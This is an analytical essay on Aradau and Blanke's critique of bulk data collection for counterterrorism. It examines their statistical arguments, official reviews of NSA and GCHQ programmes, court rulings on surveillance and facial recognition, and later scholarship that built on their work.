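Aradau and Blanke also compare security with web search, where Google's engineers found that more data often helped more than better algorithms, because the words that matter recur across billions of pages. They argue that security agencies are looking for the equivalent of rare words, which such methods neglect. The comparison partly works against their argument, because bigger collections are the usual remedy for rare words. A word that people use once in every million words will appear about a thousand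 times in a collection of a billion, which is enough to learn how people use it. But this remedy depends on a program recognising the word each time it appears, and a plotter's phone call looks like anybody else's until someone has identified the plotter.

### Heavy tails

Aradau and Blanke say that security-relevant activities are "generally heavy-tailed" because only a small number of people conduct them. This describes rarity rather than a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values, though uncommon, are far more common than they would be in a bell curve, as is true of income but not height.

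To support their point about terrorism, Aradau and Blanke cite Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), which studies how many people terrorist attacks kill and injure. Its database held more than 28,000 attacks since 1968, of which 10,878 killed or injured someone. Deadly attacks killed 4.35 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch record 2,749 deaths in the 2001 attack on New York, nearly 87 standard deviations above that average, which would be practically impossible if deaths per attack followed a bell curve.

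They found that a power law fits much better. In a power law, the frequency of attacks with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, where α sets how fast attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. For attacks with a dozen deaths or more, they estimated α at about 2.38. At that value, each doubling of the minimum death toll makes attacks about 2.6 times as rare.

Aradau and Blanke, borrowing a phrase from the data scientist Philipp Janert, call heavy-tailed distributions "distributions without expectations", meaning that they have no mean. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no mean, but a power law has a finite one whenever its exponent, α, is greater than 2. The estimates of α for deaths (2.38), injuries (2.46) and total casualties (2.48) are all above 2. But the variance is finite only when α is greater than 3, and all three estimates are lower. So the average death toll exists, but it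 is a poor guide to the next attack, and one huge attack can shift it a long way.

Aradau and Blanke's next inference, that events outside the tail indicate nothing about events in it, is weaker. Clauset and colleagues conclude nearly the reverse, that there is "no fundamental difference between small and large events", because one distribution fits both. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) explains that researchers can therefore learn about extremely rare events by studying common ones, much as seismologists learn about great earthquakes from small ones.

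Clauset and colleagues measure the size of attacks by the number of casualties. They don't study phone calls, hotel stays or what sets plotters apart from their neighbours, so their paper can't support Aradau and Blanke's further claim that an analyst learns little about suspects from the behaviour of innocent people. The hotel example suggests that an analyst does learn something useful, since nobody can tell whether two shared stays are suspicious without knowing how often ordinary people stay in hotels. But a modest sample would be enough to find that out, so this is no reason to collect everyone's records.

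### No free lunch

In their most general reply, Aradau and Blanke write that, without assumptions about the data, a data-mining algorithm does no better on new information than a random prediction, however large the data set. They base this on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

Suppose a program is given a million callers, each labeled "harmless" or "suspicious", and has to label the next one. Suppose too that every possible way of labeling callers is equally likely to be correct. Of the ways that match the first million labels, half label the next caller harmless and half suspicious. Under that assumption, neither a million examples nor a billion would help the program label the next caller correctly.

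Wolpert and Macready's own theorem is about optimisation, the search for the best of many options, but the reasoning is similar. Every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In nearly all of those problems the data have no pattern, so the people someone rang yesterday would be no guide to the people they will ring tomorrow. Actual phone records are full of patterns. Once an analyst assumes even a little regularity, some algorithms beat others and more data usually helps.

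The theorem does rule out the idea that, with enough data, analysts can find terrorists without a theory of what to look for. Somebody has to decide what might count as a sign of a plotter. Aradau and Blanke give the example of an analyst who treats everyone calling a certain number in Maryland as a suspect. The records don't determine that choice, and the analyst can get it wrong. In *The signature of security*, Aradau goes much further, likening big-data reasoning to astrology. That seems too strong, because an analyst can work out beforehand how many innocent pairs a hotel test will catch, and astrologers offer nothing comparable.

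### What the official reviews found

Such arguments can show that a method is likely to work badly, but not whether the agencies caught anyone with it. Official findings from both countries address that question.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board saw classified material on the American phone-records programme. In its 2014 report, quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*, the Board concluded that the programme had shown "only limited value" and recommended that the government end it. It had not found "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

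The Board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value. It reported again in 2020, as Congress considered whether to renew the narrower programme that had replaced this one under the USA Freedom Act. Two of its newer members recalled the split in the *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*.

British campaigners relied heavily on the Board's 2014 findings when they challenged bulk powers at home. The British government then asked David Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine four such powers in a bill before Parliament: bulk interception, bulk acquisition of communications data, bulk personal datasets and bulk "equipment interference" (hacking). In his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), he found a proven operational case for the first three and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for hacking, according to Professional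 Security.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Board was judging a single counterterrorism programme that held domestic call records, and it looked for cases in which the programme had changed the result. Anderson was judging broad powers that the agencies also use against spies, cyber-attacks, organised crime and child sexual abuse. A power can be useful against one of these threats without having stopped a bombing. Bulk acquisition is the closest of the four powers to the American programme, so his finding on it is the hardest to reconcile with the Board's.

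Anderson considered whether other methods could have been as effective, the question Felten had raised about phone records. But he looked only at the operational case, as the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) stresses. He also had little time. Liberty (2016), a campaign group that cautiously welcomed the review, notes that he delivered his report two months after the government published his terms of reference.

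Neither review does much to test Aradau and Blanke's four replies. The American programme traced links from numbers already under suspicion, so its poor results are not evidence that pattern-searching fails. British successes with bulk data are evidence for pattern-searching only if analysts achieved them that way. Aradau and Blanke remark in a footnote that the shortage of thwarted plots never weakened the haystack argument. Officials were always talking about the *next* attack, and past results cannot rule out that a missing piece of data will matter then.

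## Criticism from inside the techniques, and its influence

Since past results could not settle an argument about the next attack, Aradau and Blanke looked for evidence in the sciences that the agencies themselves rely on. Philosophers call this immanent critique: judging a practice by standards and knowledge it already depends on, instead of by a principle from outside. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

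1. Intelligence agencies present their claims about data as scientific, and employ computer scientists, mathematicians and physicists.
2. Their methods are unlikely to be far ahead of the state of the art in universities and companies.
3. Debates in computer and information science contradict several of the agencies' claims.
4. So critics can challenge those claims without access to any secrets.

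Critics who start from privacy often reach a stalemate, because officials can always reply that safety justifies some intrusion. An immanent critic accepts the goal of safety, at least for the sake of argument, and asks whether bulk collection could achieve it. If it makes nobody safer, officials cannot use safety to justify the intrusion.

If critics must inspect an algorithm before they can criticise it, an agency can escape criticism by keeping the algorithm secret. This is a problem for critics who concentrate on secrecy, such as the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who writes of a "black box society" run by algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. Critics who warn of a "Big Data revolution" have already accepted the agencies' flattering claim that their work is revolutionary. Aradau and Blanke worry that scholars who ignore the actual methods will criticise "only the science fiction of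 security analytics".

Aradau and Blanke were probably too pessimistic about privacy, since the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Britain on that ground. Their approach also has weaknesses. The objection that a method fails loses force once engineers improve it, whereas an objection on principle to recording everyone's calls doesn't depend on how well the search works. Critics who work from inside the techniques also have to get the science right, and Aradau and Blanke did not always do so, as their use of the deep-learning tutorial shows.

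### How new is Big Data?

Aradau and Blanke end with four "theses on critique". The first is that Big Data theories and methods are less new and less revolutionary than security officials, and many of their academic critics, suggest. Instead of assuming a revolution, critics should see the use of Big Data for security as what the French philosopher Michel Foucault called an "inflection of the curve", a change of direction and not a clean break. The others are:

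- Data deserves study in its own right, including how people make it into different kinds, and critics should not simply treat it as a form of knowledge.
- Decisions have not simply passed from people to computers, so critics should study how the two divide the work.
- No algorithm is "unreasonably effective", so critics need to understand the methods and routines that analysts use.

The thesis about novelty is right about many of the methods, but old methods can have new effects with enough data. Aradau and Blanke's *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error* (2021) gives a good example. Neural networks were already an old technique when Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling ImageNet, a huge database of labelled pictures, in 2007. In the early 2010s a good program got about 25 per cent of the pictures wrong in ImageNet's yearly contest. In 2012 a neural network called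 AlexNet cut that to 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up got about 26 per cent wrong. Foucault's phrase describes this quite well, though people whose faces the police now scan might reasonably call it a revolution.

Aradau and Blanke have not been entirely consistent about novelty. In *Governing others* (2017), they studied how intelligence agencies look for anomalies, meaning data points unlike the rest. An anomaly might be a "dot" far from other dots, a "spike" in activity over time, or an unusual "node" in a network. An analyst can flag one without any account of who the enemy is or what makes a person dangerous. Aradau and Blanke call this a "mutation in the logics of security" that challenges existing critical vocabularies, which sounds more like a break with earlier logics than a modification of them.

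Separating the technique from its use can reconcile the two positions. Statisticians were publishing procedures for finding outlying observations by 1969, long before agencies applied such methods to whole populations. In their 2022 book, Aradau and Blanke settle on a "distinctive, but not radically rupturing transformation", which is close to their initial position.

### Can outsiders know what a secret agency can do?

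The assumption that agencies are not far ahead of published science is easy to doubt, because outsiders cannot check it directly. In the 2019 interview that Aradau and colleagues published, she gave three reasons for it: leaks had shown nothing beyond the state of the art, the number of classes of algorithm is limited, and academics who do security research for DARPA, the American military's research agency, often go on to publish it.

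She also thought that scholars make too much of secrecy. Companies keep secrets from competitors, and academics keep their interviewees' names confidential, so a researcher can treat an agency's secrecy as fairly ordinary and work around it. Getting inside the agency might not help much either, because even experts often find the technology hard to understand.

The leaks are the best of her three reasons because they allow a direct comparison. For their 2017 article, Aradau and Blanke compared documents leaked by Snowden with surveys of the computer science literature. One document was a 2012 NSA presentation on SKYNET, a programme that used machine learning to look for terrorist couriers in mobile phone records. SKYNET relied on random forests, a method that the statistician Leo Breiman had published in 2001. Here, at least, the NSA was using a well-known tool for the pattern-searching that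 it said it did not do with Americans' phone records. But Snowden could leak only what he had access to, and very few people might have known about a real breakthrough.

Aradau and Blanke's 2022 book offers some further support, though it is weaker than it looks. The book cites a 2021 finding by NSCAI, a US commission chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that security agencies were "lagging behind" companies in using technologies such as AI. But the mandate for NSCAI's *The Final Report* covered defence as well as national security, and the remark seems to concern the Department of Defense. The NSA belongs to that department, but slow adoption in the army is little evidence about the NSA's mathematicians. An organisation can also be slow to adopt a technology that some of its staff understand very well.

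The best-known counterexample comes from GCHQ. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages, because anyone can use a published key to lock a message that only the holder of a private key can open. James Ellis proposed the idea inside GCHQ around 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT independently found a scheme much like Cocks's the following year. The agency was therefore several years ahead of the open literature, but it did not reveal its work until 1997.

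Cryptography is a special case because few people outside the agencies worked on it seriously in the early 1970s. Many companies and academics have worked on data mining for decades, so the agencies are less likely to have a secret lead in it. Still, the cryptography example shows that such a lead can't be ruled out.

This matters more for some of the article's claims than for others. A secret advance could disprove a claim about what computers cannot do without people, but it could not change how many innocent pairs a given hotel test will flag by chance, so that calculation applies to the NSA as much as to anyone. Aradau and Blanke needed their assumption mainly for claims about what computers cannot do, and published advances have already weakened some of those.

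The assumption also requires companies to publish what they know, which is hard to reconcile with Aradau's remark that they keep secrets from competitors. The open literature may therefore not cover everything commercial laboratories can do, let alone what agencies can.

### What the appeals court used

Even correct technical criticism has to persuade people with power if it is to have influence. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the appeals court drew on Felten's declaration and other expert submissions and, as Aradau and Blanke report, accepted that metadata reveals information about individuals. But the judges treated this as a point about privacy and did not take up the experts' more radical argument that the boundary between metadata and other data is unstable.

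Aradau and Blanke give the judgment too little credit when they complain that the court left official assumptions about surveillance by computers unquestioned. The judges pointed out that, by the government's own admission, the NSA's computers searched the entire database each time an analyst ran a query, and so searched the ACLU's records too. They held that using a machine might lessen the intrusion but did not take away the ACLU's standing to object. This answers the "never seen by any person" defence fairly directly, using only an ordinary fact about how databases work.

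Aradau and Blanke are right, though, that the court did not examine the powers of algorithms. The judges did not need to decide whether collecting more data helps to find terrorists, and did not do so, because the question before them was whether everyone's call records could be "relevant" to an investigation. The computer scientists helped to explain why the programme mattered, but the court decided the case on the wording of the statute.

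### When pointing out errors changes little

Also in 2015, Aradau published *The signature of security*, an essay that casts doubt on the article's whole approach. It compares data mining with the work of the Securitate, the secret police of communist Romania. Securitate officers collected everyday details about people and worried about getting them wrong. Some wrote "Is this true?" in the margins of reports. One officer decided that the anthropologist Katherine Verdery was not an American spy, while others decided she was.

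Aradau argues that with big data, errors no longer cause that kind of trouble. Data scientists expect messy data, give it a "veracity" score and design algorithms that tolerate mistakes. Secrecy also protects the results. When Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee listed examples of the rules GCHQ used to select communications, it blanked out every one, so readers had to trust a process they could not examine. Aradau concludes that big data makes "our vocabularies of epistemic critique inoperative", meaning the usual ways of challenging a claim to knowledge stop working. If she is right, an article about false positives and overfitting would have little effect on the agencies.

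An engineer who accepts that some records are wrong can still find errors in the system's conclusions by testing whether it picks out the right people. The comparison with the Securitate is also a little too generous to the older method, since its officers filled nearly 3,000 pages on Verdery despite the notes in the margin. Aradau's argument about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders usually cannot run such tests.

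Aradau and Blanke make the argument more carefully in their 2021 study of facial recognition. They begin in the nineteenth century, when Alphonse Bertillon identified suspects by measuring their bodies and Francis Galton promoted fingerprints instead. Both men tried to keep error within limits, and a method that exceeded those limits risked losing its credibility. Galton used this against Bertillon, arguing that body measurements would falsely identify too many people.

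During training, a machine learning program compares its output with the correct answer and adjusts itself to reduce the gap, so each error helps to improve it. Designers also choose between a system that catches nearly every suspect but flags many innocent people and one that flags few innocent people but misses some suspects. A campaigner who publicises a high error rate may therefore only give the engineers their next target. When critics showed that facial recognition did worse on darker-skinned people, one result was a large-scale effort to collect more facial images in Africa and Asia.

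British police forces kept using the technology despite such criticism. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in 2018 that their systems were wrong nine times out of ten. That figure counts alerts, not faces scanned, so it partly reflects the same arithmetic as the hotel example. The police called their deployments "trials", which made errors sound like a normal part of learning. The Information Commissioner's Office complained that South Wales Police, after more than fifty deployments, had still not said what would count as success or when the trial would end.

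Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court over its use of facial recognition. The High Court in Cardiff ruled against him in 2019, partly because an officer checked each match before acting on it. This reasoning is awkward for the 2015 article. When officials defended bulk collection by saying that no person looked at most of the data, Aradau and Blanke replied that people are involved at every stage. South Wales Police used a similar point to defend facial recognition, saying that a person was always involved. Critics who point out the human part in a system may therefore give its owners a defence, unless they also show how well the person does the job.

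Bridges won on appeal in 2020. On discrimination, the Court of Appeal ruled for him because the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The force had not checked, so the judges did not have to decide how much error is too much. Exposing error seems to work best where the law already obliges someone to check for it. Protest can also help. After the Black Lives Matter demonstrations of 2020, IBM stopped developing facial recognition, Microsoft said it would not sell its version to the police, and Amazon suspended police use for a year.

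Besides criticising the system's errors, Big Brother Watch told Parliament that even an accurate system would be too great a threat to privacy and to the balance of power between citizen and state. That is probably wise, since arguments about error weaken as the software improves.

In the 2022 book, Aradau and Blanke decided to study algorithms "even when they appear not to work". Reports had concluded that the Chicago police's crime-prediction software did not work, yet companies kept producing and selling such software. Critics who stop at that conclusion may miss the software's effects. A program that predicts crime badly can still mark some streets as suspicious and others as safe, and police may patrol accordingly.

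That is a sensible way to study the effects of an algorithm, but it plays down the argument that a programme produces poor results, which sometimes succeeds. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended ending the phone-records programme partly because it had achieved so little. Officials who have to justify a budget may care about poor results even if arguments about privacy don't move them.

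### What scholars took from the article

Aradau later broadened the idea of a division of labour between humans and computers. In the 2015 paper, the humans were mostly engineers and analysts who train, test and correct systems. Aradau and colleagues record that when Matthias Leese asked her about the phrase in a 2019 interview, she turned to labour in the everyday sense. Her example was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where low-paid workers in poorer countries do small tasks that computers cannot do alone. She thought that spelling out who does what also guards against visions of robots taking over the world, which in her view undermine serious criticism.

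Bellanova and González Fuster (2019) describe *Composting and computing* as a response to Aradau and Blanke's call to approach data "as an object of inquiry". They complain that scholars in critical security studies, the study of how threats are defined and with what effects, usually treat data as simply there for algorithms to work on. They list the 2015 article among a few notable exceptions.

Aradau and Blanke suggest two ways to study what happens to data. "Composting" focuses on how data decays and gets reused. For example, airlines' passenger records can have the names removed under European rules and then be used to train software that assesses the risk posed by other travellers. "Computing" focuses on how data and bodies shape each other. Some governments check where asylum seekers say they come from by recording their voices and using software to compare them with a database of dialects.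 The comparison depends on people from one region sharing a recognisable way of speaking, so someone who grew up in several places may seem to be lying.

Bellanova and González Fuster prefer the word "compositions" because they do not think security practice consists of "clear-cut assemblages". They want to stress the continual work of putting things together, which is close to the meaning DeLanda thought the English word "assemblage" had lost. The passenger records illustrate this well because the same data changes legal status and use several times without leaving the system.

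Bellanova and González Fuster adopt Aradau and Blanke's question but little of their method. The 2015 article tests official claims against computing textbooks, while Bellanova and González Fuster draw on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway and the sound installations of the Japanese artist Ryoji Ikeda, who turns scientific datasets into noise and light. This helps them notice the storing, cleaning and reuse of data, which critics of algorithms tend to skip. They do not try to show that an agency's claim is false, and their approach does not give them a way to do so.
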